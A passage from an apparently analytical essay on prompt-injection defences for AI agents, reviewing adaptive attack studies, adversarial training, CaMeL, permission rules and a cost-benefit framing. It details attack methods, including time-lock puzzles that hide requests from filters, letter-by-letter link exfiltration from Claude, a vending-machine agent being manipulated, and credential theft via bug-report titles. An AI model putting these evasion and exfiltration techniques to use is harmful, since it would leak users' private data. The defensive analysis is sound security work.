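| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Three separate filters that look for hostile text | Above 90% for each |
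| PIGuard | A filter that looks for hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test task to see whether incoming text diverts a model | 100% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and looks for repeated actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so the table doesn't rank them.

MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, is the clearest example of how much a static test can miss. Attacks prepared in advance succeeded in only 2% of cases against an AI agent that used the model, while the adaptive search succeeded in 96%.

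The automated attackers had some advantages that a real one might lack. They saw a filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing a company wouldn't. They also had plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much work it would take. But these advantages don't explain the whole result. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, who had only limited feedback, collectively succeeded every time.

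The study is therefore strong evidence for premise 2 when the attacker is determined and well equipped, but it doesn't measure how many of a company's attackers are like that. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and call them a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence. They judge some other defences much more harshly, and conclude that MetaSecAlign provides essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker.

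### The models' own resistance

AI companies also train their main models to resist injection, and the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested this training directly. Over three weeks, participants competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes found 8,648 successful attacks, including some against each of the 13 models. The success rate per attempt stayed fairly steady for each model. If each model had only a few gaps, the rate would probably have dropped as participants used them up.

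But attempts against the weakest model succeeded 17 times as often as attempts against the strongest. General ability explained little of this difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but 8.5% of attempts worked against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness depends more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is. Developers can therefore make their models more robust, even though none had blocked every attack.

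Attackers also gained little from practising on weak models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, though attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 often worked on the others. An attacker targeting a well-defended assistant may therefore have to develop the attack on a similarly strong model.

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks. Of these, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. This is a real improvement, but the test was static for the newer model because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

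### Training against an automated attacker

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger effort to make its models robust. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained one model to attack others while the others learned to resist. A round of training works roughly as follows:

1. A program picks a task, such as answering a question from a web search, and selects one piece of text that the attacker may change.
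2. The attacking model, GPT-Red, tries out attacks on a defending model, sees what happens and submits its best one.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one if it resists and also finishes the user's task.

The defender has to finish the task because otherwise it could learn to refuse everything. As each side improves, the other has to find new methods. This is a form of adversarial training, the approach that held up in 2018, but the attacker is a trained model instead of a fixed procedure. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for the corresponding stage of training its main models. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

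GPT-5.6 did better than OpenAI's earlier models on every test, but how well it did depended on the attacks:

- OpenAI replayed the attacks that people had written for the public competition. None of them worked, once a person had corrected one grading error.
- GPT-Red then wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. On average, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- OpenAI had also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some whole types of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests.

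The result of under 4% may overstate the model's robustness, because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker used in the test. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't tried. GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. However, OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards used in its products, which made the attacks more likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

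They also measured how much an attacker gains by adapting. With the same number of attempts, an attacking model succeeded in more cases when it could see the result of each attempt before making the next than when it made them all independently. This advantage grew with the number of attempts, and the formula for repeated attempts leaves it out.

GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

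Limiting the number of guesses, as a cash machine does, may not help against this kind of attack. An attacker who can rent the model behind an assistant, or build a reasonable imitation of the whole system, can make most of the failed attempts where the victim can't count them.

### Stronger attackers against Gemini 4

By autumn 2026, the human attacks from the competition were too weak to test the best models. Fewer than 1% of them succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report published in November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether prompt injection was solved or the attackers had not been good enough.

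The evaluation used 100 scenarios in which an assistant works for a user and reads one piece of text that the attacker controls. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the assistant record a set of blood-pressure readings. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant takes exactly the action the attacker wanted, with almost exactly the right details.

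Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked on each scenario in teams of two. They could share notes, look up the best attempts so far and see how each new attempt had scored. Each copy had 20 attempts, or queries, for a total of 320 per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each defending model resisted all 320.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 queries |
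|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

People who defend partial mitigations can point to the results for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash and two older Flash models all failed to break it within 150 queries in any scenario. The same three attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in more than 80 of the 100 scenarios. Training a model to resist injection can clearly make a large difference.

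Willison's supporters can point to the same row, where the strongest attacker, another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, won 13 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 by the end. In a separate set of runs, two weaker attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each won about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no company can cut off an attacker who uses them.

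Gemini 4 Argon would easily pass a 99% test if the tester counted attempts rather than scenarios. It resisted every attack in 66 of 100 scenarios, in which attackers were allowed about 21,000 attempts in total. In each of the other 34, the search stopped at the first successful attempt. If the attackers used their full allowance in the 66 scenarios, more than 99.8% of all attempts failed, although an attack succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

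The attackers also seem to have improved. They won 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries, then 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170. The share of remaining scenarios they won per query rose by more than half. If they had learned nothing, they would probably have slowed down, because the easiest scenarios would fall first. The numbers are small, so chance could explain some of the difference. But nobody knows how many of the 66 unbroken scenarios would survive 3,000 queries, and Athalye and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a test is meaningless if it restricts the attacker to fewer than several thousand steps.

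Saving successful attacks helped the attacker even more. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with no stored strategies, the defender resisted attacks of up to 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could store what had worked in one scenario and reuse it in later ones, the figure fell to 5%.

Attackers also did better when they could read the defending model's private reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon's score against Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 100% to 92%. A company can prevent this by keeping the reasoning hidden.

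### How far the DeepMind results apply to products

The models would probably resist attacks better in a product than they did in the study. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety filters and other protections that Google places around its models, and they gave the attackers harmless goals. A model that records some blood-pressure readings for an attacker might still refuse to forward its user's passwords, because that request is clearly harmful.

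They deliberately chose harmless goals, to test whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source rather than whether it knows what is dangerous. They add that an attacker may be able to combine harmless steps into a harmful result. For example, listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

A smaller test by the same researchers gives a rough idea of how much the conditions matter. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from an older benchmark in which the attackers' goals are malicious. Google's outside protections were on, unlike in the main study. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries. In the main study, it succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The scenarios and the number of queries also differed, so the lower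 success rate can't be attributed entirely to the protections.

Results also depend heavily on how good the attacker is. Prompt Siren, an open-source attack program, succeeded in only 2 of those 80 scenarios. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two well-known jailbreaking methods to AI agents, and Kurakin and colleagues cite it as evidence that older automatic optimisation methods work less well on larger and newer models.

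Premise 2 therefore needs to specify the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon could do worse next year without changing, because attackers will have better models. Better models don't help attackers get past a correctly used parameterised query.

### A guarantee for small changes to an image

For image classifiers, there is a defence with a mathematical proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and build a more stable one from it:

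1. Add random noise to every pixel of the image.
2. Ask the original classifier to label the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times and return the most common label.

A small change to the image barely alters the range of noisy copies that the classifier is likely to see, so it can't change the vote by much. Suppose the most common label has probability p_A and the next most common has probability p_B. If σ is the strength of the noise, no change smaller than

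R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where the brightest value is 1. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

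This is a complete defence by the earlier definition. The class of attacks is every change smaller than R, and the theorem holds for any original classifier, even a neural network that nobody understands. The program has to estimate p_A and p_B from a sample of noisy copies, and an unlucky sample could give bad estimates. But as with an encryption key, that risk comes from the defender's own random numbers, and the defender can make it as small as they like.

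However, the guarantee comes with lower accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The middle column below shows the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly and was guaranteed to keep labelling correctly after any change up to the given size.

| Size of change | Correct and guaranteed | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
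| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise protects against larger changes but also hides what is in the picture. With enough noise to protect against the largest changes in the table, the classifier mislabels more than half of all images even when nobody attacks it.

The threat model is also narrow. An attacker who changes 1,000 pixels by 20 levels each makes a change of size about 2.5, which a guarantee for size 1.0 doesn't cover, even if the picture looks much the same to a person. Prompt injection fits the threat model even less well, because the attacker usually writes the whole email or web page, so the attack doesn't have to resemble any original text. The theorem proves that a defence built on an AI model can be complete for some class of attacks, but it doesn't protect an assistant that reads email.

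### When no fast filter can work

By contrast, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that inspect prompts before they reach a language model. If time-lock puzzles exist, then for some models no filter can stop every harmful prompt while letting nearly all innocent ones through and running much faster than the model. The researchers think the speed requirement is realistic because a filter as powerful as the model could replace it.

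A time-lock puzzle is a message that anybody can lock quickly but that takes a long computation to unlock. In the best-known version, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, chooses a number r, and locks the message with the key

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the two primes has to do the squarings one after another, and that using more computers doesn't help. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a billion and n is 2,048 bits long, the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications.

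The proof uses such a puzzle to smuggle a request past the filter:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and encodes it so that it looks like a string of random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random bits to choose its words. The attacker supplies the puzzle's bits instead, and the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
3. The model works backwards from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

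The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. It might stop 99% of ordinary attacks, but it would block these prompts no more often than it blocks innocent ones.

The proof depends on a model built to perform the third step, and ordinary assistants don't look for puzzles hidden in the wording of their prompts. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may seem contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason to worry about a model from an untrusted source, which somebody could have tampered with, but it isn't evidence that a filter protecting an ordinary model must fail.

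They also prove a version in which the filter can take much longer than the model, up to any polynomial amount of time. But that version requires the model to help the attacker, either through a secret the two share or by publishing an encryption key that attackers can use.

Ball and colleagues prove that no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A company that wants a guarantee for its own model has to know something about how that model works, and a vendor who promises one for every model is overpromising. The theorems don't determine what share of everyday attacks a filter can stop.

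Another of their theorems shows that some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that recognising the harm is as hard as solving a time-lock puzzle. Harm might be similarly hard to recognise in a long business plan whose consequences nobody can foresee. But Ball and colleagues note that if harm is easy to recognise, a filter for it is easy to build. For example, if an assistant is about to forward a password-reset email outside the company, an ordinary program can check the address against a list, and the theorem doesn't rule out that check working every time.

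## Fixed rules around a model that can be fooled

A program that checks an outgoing email's address against a list gives the same result whether or not an attacker has fooled the model that wrote the email. Some engineers want to protect whole AI agents this way. They assume that hostile text will sometimes take control of the model, so they use fixed rules, enforced by ordinary code, to limit what the model can then do.

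### The confusable deputy

David C recommends this approach because a language model has no internal boundary between data and instructions. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs and can approve candidates for interview. A candidate, who has no such power, could hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

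Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who asked for each action. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that no such repair exists for it. He advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, which are the functions it can call to send an email or change a file. If they can't accept that risk, he suggests they consider doing without a language model.

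Even without that boundary, training could in principle produce a model that always distinguishes its user's instructions from a stranger's. But nobody could confirm this by inspecting the model, and attackers still beat Gemini 4 Argon in a third of the scenarios in Google DeepMind's test.

David C also passes on a rule from a conversation between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the mailbox of Marvin's owner, so Marvin shouldn't be able to search it while handling a stranger's email. This would stop the theft of the password-reset messages, but it would also stop Marvin from checking the owner's calendar when a stranger asks for a meeting, which is the kind of job people want an assistant for.

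### Cutting the path to the attacker

Willison has a less restrictive rule against data theft. He warns against giving an agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

Removing any one of these blocks the theft, even if the attacker controls the model completely. An agent with no private data has nothing for an attacker to steal. If the agent reads only trusted text, the attacker can't give it instructions. And if it can't send anything out, the attacker won't receive any passwords it collects from the mailbox.

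The last condition, that the agent can't send data out, is harder to meet than it sounds. An agent can leak data by requesting a web page or loading an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text. It can also show the user a link that contains the data and sends it when clicked. Still, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making a product much less useful, and vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking it.

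Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other damage. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message that contains instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient before the assistant sends it.

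The protection depends on what the developer considers sensitive. OpenAI's vending-machine agent talks to customers and changes prices. A developer who didn't consider the price list a sensitive system would count only two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. GPT-Red could still get an expensive item for 50 cents.

Developers can also leave gaps when they separate an agent from sensitive systems. Willison describes an attack on the coding tool Cline, whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that did. An attacker who injected instructions through the title of a bug report could plant files there and steal the credentials when the publishing process loaded the files. Somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline before the developers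 had dealt with the problem.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions, but people approve too many of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to use a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says its AI-based auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for auto mode. Still, a rule that falls back on human approval may protect users less than a partial AI filter.

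### CaMeL on one email

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an agent keep all three abilities but controls how data moves between them. Its designers include Christoph Kern, who described Google's safe database libraries, and Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped break many earlier defences.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses this example, which works as follows:

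1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns Bob's address. The program accepts only text in the form of an email address.
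4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case, the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the address isn't on the user's list, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

In simplified form, the program is:

```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
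send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

If the email contains an order to forward the user's passwords, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it has no tool for searching the mailbox or sending anything. It can still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison proposed the pair of models in 2023 without noticing this weakness, which the CaMeL paper pointed out. The labels and the policy check are meant to address it.

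### What CaMeL guarantees

The privileged model writes the program before any hostile text arrives, just as a database sets the structure of a parameterised query before it receives the values. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Text that a tool returns can affect which branch runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

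CaMeL meets the definition of a complete defence. The class of inputs is every text that a tool could return, and the harm is an action outside the plan. The guarantee holds if the interpreter works correctly and the user's request contains no text from an attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a user may unknowingly paste such text into a request, and CaMeL would treat it as trusted.

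The policies provide a separate guarantee about where data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related Microsoft design called FIDES, which can label each piece of data with the people allowed to read it. When an agent combines two pieces, only people who could read both may read the result. If Ann and Bob can read one report, and Bob and Carol can read another, the label on a joint summary is

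{Ann, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob}.

Ordinary code can then refuse to send the summary to Carol, whether or not the model has been fooled about her. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and injections. Practical attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off.

Neither guarantee makes the content of a message correct. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that it can rewrite the body of the email, so the boss might read that the user has resigned.

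A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the quarantined model may return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects the month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The most a hostile file can then do is get itself included, which the attacker could have achieved by submitting an invoice. This works because the task needs only a yes or no. A developer can't limit a summary this way, because it has to contain free text, which the attacker can influence.

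Labels also don't catch every leak. Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking protects what they call explicit secrecy, which covers data that a program copies or calculates from. But a program can also reveal information through its choice of actions. If it opens one public web page when the user's diary contains a hospital appointment and another when it doesn't, the owner of the pages learns which is true without receiving any of its text. More generally, if an attacker can see which of k permitted actions an agent takes, each action can reveal up to log₂ k bits.

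Finally, users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers give this as one reason that prompt injection is "not fully solved", in a passage that Willison quotes. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he struggles with such rules himself.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without any policies. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on the messaging service Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

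The first two agents to handle the data kept to their plans. But the coordinator then gave the notification agent its instructions in roughly this form:

`"Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary`

The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and wrote a plan that also emailed the outsider. The coordinator had made the same mistake as a programmer who pastes a visitor's name into a SQL command.

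The repair by Peters-Gill and colleagues, multi-CaMeL, is also similar: agents send trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a benchmark they adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent alone and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers found the flaw by following where the untrusted text went, and anyone who looked only at the 0.2% could easily have missed it.

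### The cost in unfinished tasks

CaMeL's designers reported that an agent using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% without it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences on five models and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the models.

Designs that limit an agent's actions vary a great deal in how much they reduce its performance. Ma and colleagues found that DRIFT, which restricts an agent to a plan based on the user's request, cut Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which sets permissions for each task and can update them along the way, lowered completion rates by at most seven percentage points. Microsoft's FIDES hides information from its planning model only when necessary, and with policy checks off it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than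 a basic agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that multi-CaMeL's performance loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, because it has to write a program, run it in a restricted interpreter, rewrite it after errors and call a second model to read untrusted text.

Some requests don't fit the design. If a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the privileged model can't write a full plan without reading the list, which may contain hostile text. Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were also the most dangerous. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request. The people who would gain most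 from a guarantee may therefore have to change how they use their assistants to get it.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's setting for ChatGPT users at higher risk, takes the simpler approach of restricting how data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to extract data. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so a request for an address with a stolen password in it never reaches the attacker's server. The setting also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads.

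Willison (2026) approved of a protection that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgement, writing that it "looks really good to me". He inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users from determined data thieves.

OpenAI claims less for the setting than the word "deterministically" might suggest. According to its help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't stop injections from reaching the model, and a hostile instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, and lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks. In company-managed workspaces, the setting doesn't automatically disable every app, so an administrator has to decide which ones to allow. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

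### A filter with no recorded leaks

A fixed rule can also be placed between the model and the user. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in the developer's instructions to a model. An attacking model then tried to extract them in rounds of ten attacks, rewriting its prompts based on what had worked.

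Five defences that used warnings, markers or input filters all failed within 277 rounds. The first to break was a combination of fixed patterns and an AI classifier that inspected the user's messages, which lasted 39. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the developer's instructions lasted all 500 rounds, and so did a combination of every defence that included this program. After repeated runs, Deep and colleagues reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

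No successes in 15,000 attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.02%, by the rule of three. But the researchers detected leaks much as the filter did, by searching replies for exact text from the instructions. If a model had revealed the token in code or spelled it out with spaces, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The result therefore shows only that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, which an engineer could have predicted from its code.

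The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, also recommend that developers keep secrets out of the model's instructions and let separate software use them when necessary. This recommendation doesn't depend on the test, because an attacker can't extract a secret, in any encoding, from a model that was never given it.

### Rules that allow too much

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so a rule that allows too much will let the same attack through every time. Willison (2026) described a case involving Claude's tool for fetching web pages. Claude can remember details about its users, and a hostile page could contain instructions to put those details into a web address and visit that address. Anthropic had therefore restricted the tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, which prevented Claude from making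 up an address that contained stolen text.

However, the rule had an exception for links on pages Claude had already fetched. The security researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and gave Claude a plausible reason to spell out the user's name by following them. The rule allowed every address, but the order of Claude's visits revealed the name. Ten visits can spell any of 26^10 strings, about 140 trillion. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer.

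Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it removed the exception. Because the exception was part of a fixed rule, engineers could identify and delete it, and no rewording of Paul's page will bring it back. The new rule may also need to be replaced, because Claude can still choose among addresses from a search. An attacker who got several pages into the results could in principle learn something from which one Claude opened. Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic had warned, when it released the tool to developers, that using it with both untrusted input and sensitive data risked leaks.

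Lists of permitted websites have failed in a similar way. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only approved sites. Anthropic's own site was on the list, so a hostile instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google address that also hosts online forms, so an attacker could use a form to collect the contents of private emails. In both cases the code enforced the list correctly, but the people who wrote the list hadn't considered everything an approved site could do.

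After a similar failure in a list of "safe" commands, Willison wrote that he doesn't trust such lists at all. He prefers to assume that an agent will do anything its program can do, and to run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox also needs rules about what may pass in and out, but the engineer has fewer to check.

### Whether agents can meet the 100% standard

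CaMeL shows that a defence for a language-model agent can work every time. Its guarantee against unplanned actions covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and having a better model doesn't help an attacker get past it. An engineer can check in advance that the privileged model receives only the user's request, and can correct the code if it doesn't. So "when applied correctly" has a definite meaning for CaMeL, as it does for parameterised queries.

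The comparison with databases fails because users often want the data an assistant reads to affect what it does. A shop loses nothing by preventing a customer's name from changing the structure of a database command, but someone who asks an assistant to deal with whatever a colleague needs wants the colleague's email to affect what happens next. An attacker's forged request may contain the same words as a colleague's real one and call for the same action. A fixed rule can check who sent the message or where the data is going, but not whether the user would have wanted the action.

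Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. So it is reasonable to demand a complete defence against data theft from an assistant that only drafts replies and sends them to colleagues. To provide the same defence in an assistant that carries out any request it receives by email, the developer would have to remove the feature that people bought it for.

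## When a partial mitigation reduces losses

If a complete defence would cost a product its main feature, the developer has to decide whether a partial mitigation is worth having. Butler Lampson (2009), a computer scientist at Microsoft, describes security as a matter of balancing the loss from breaches against the cost of preventing them. He defines the loss as the chance of a breach multiplied by the expense of dealing with it. The worth of a mitigation over a year is then

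worth = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − cost.

A mitigation is worth deploying if this figure is positive and no available alternative has a higher one. The alternatives include other mitigations, redesigning the system and not running it. The burden includes expense, false alarms and lost features, but Lampson thinks most of it is the time people spend typing passwords, responding to warnings and finding ways round restrictions.

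### A million accounts and one wallet

Suppose an online shop has a million customer accounts. Each year criminals take over 10,000 of them using passwords stolen from other websites, and each takeover costs $200. The criminals try each account once and move on. The shop can add a login check that stops 99% of these attempts and costs 50 cents per customer, mostly in time.

| | Calculation | Amount |
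|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the check | 10,000 × $200 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss with the check | 100 × $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the check | 1,000,000 × $0.50 | $500,000 |
| Worth | | $1,480,000 |

Now suppose a company keeps $50 million of cryptocurrency in one online wallet. A gang is prepared to make 1,000 attempts to steal it, any of which would succeed if nothing stopped it. The company can install a check that stops 99% of attempts and costs $20,000 a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

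1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%.

The check reduces the expected loss by only about $2,200, so the company would do better without it. Keeping the wallet offline would be better still. If that cost $300,000 a year in staff and delays, and left a 1% chance of theft, the company's expected worth would be $49.2 million.

The check fails in the company's case because one persistent attacker can keep attempting the same theft. If a lockout limited the gang to ten attempts, the chance of theft would be just under 10%, and the same check would save about $45 million. A mitigation that slows attackers down can therefore make a 99% filter much more valuable.

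Lampson says that all of these quantities are usually unknown and that people seldom even try to estimate them. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to call a mitigation worthwhile or worthless has to state their assumptions about the attackers and the alternatives.

Lampson also writes that "security is not about perfection", because complicated systems have bugs, people set them up wrongly, and security gets in the way of other things people want. This is consistent with Willison's point about parameterised queries, since Lampson is talking about whole systems and lists SQL injection among the bugs that let an input escape control. He suggests that people keep valuable data on one machine, which accepts input only from sources they can hold accountable, and do riskier things on another that they can reset.

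### How well login checks work

Some of the best field evidence for partial mitigations comes from online accounts. When Google notices a suspicious attempt to sign in, for instance from a new location, it asks for extra proof of identity. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, reported how often this stopped hijackers during a year-long study by Google and two universities:

| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
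|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Phishing uses fake messages and websites to trick people into revealing their passwords. A more elaborate fake site can also get past text-message verification by asking for the code that Google has just sent. Questions such as where the user last signed in stopped bots but did much worse than text messages against phishing. They could block as few as 10% of phishing attacks, because victims can give away the answers too.

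Most users don't need to worry much about targeted attacks. Thomas and Moscicki estimated that only one user in a million faced attackers like the criminal groups that offered to break into a chosen account for about $750 and might keep trying for more than a month. A text-message code that stops 76% of targeted attacks is therefore a good mitigation for Google's users as a whole, but a poor one for a journalist someone has hired such a group to hack. Google recommends its Advanced Protection Program to people at high risk. Nobody in the study who used only security keys, physical devices for signing in, fell for targeted phishing.

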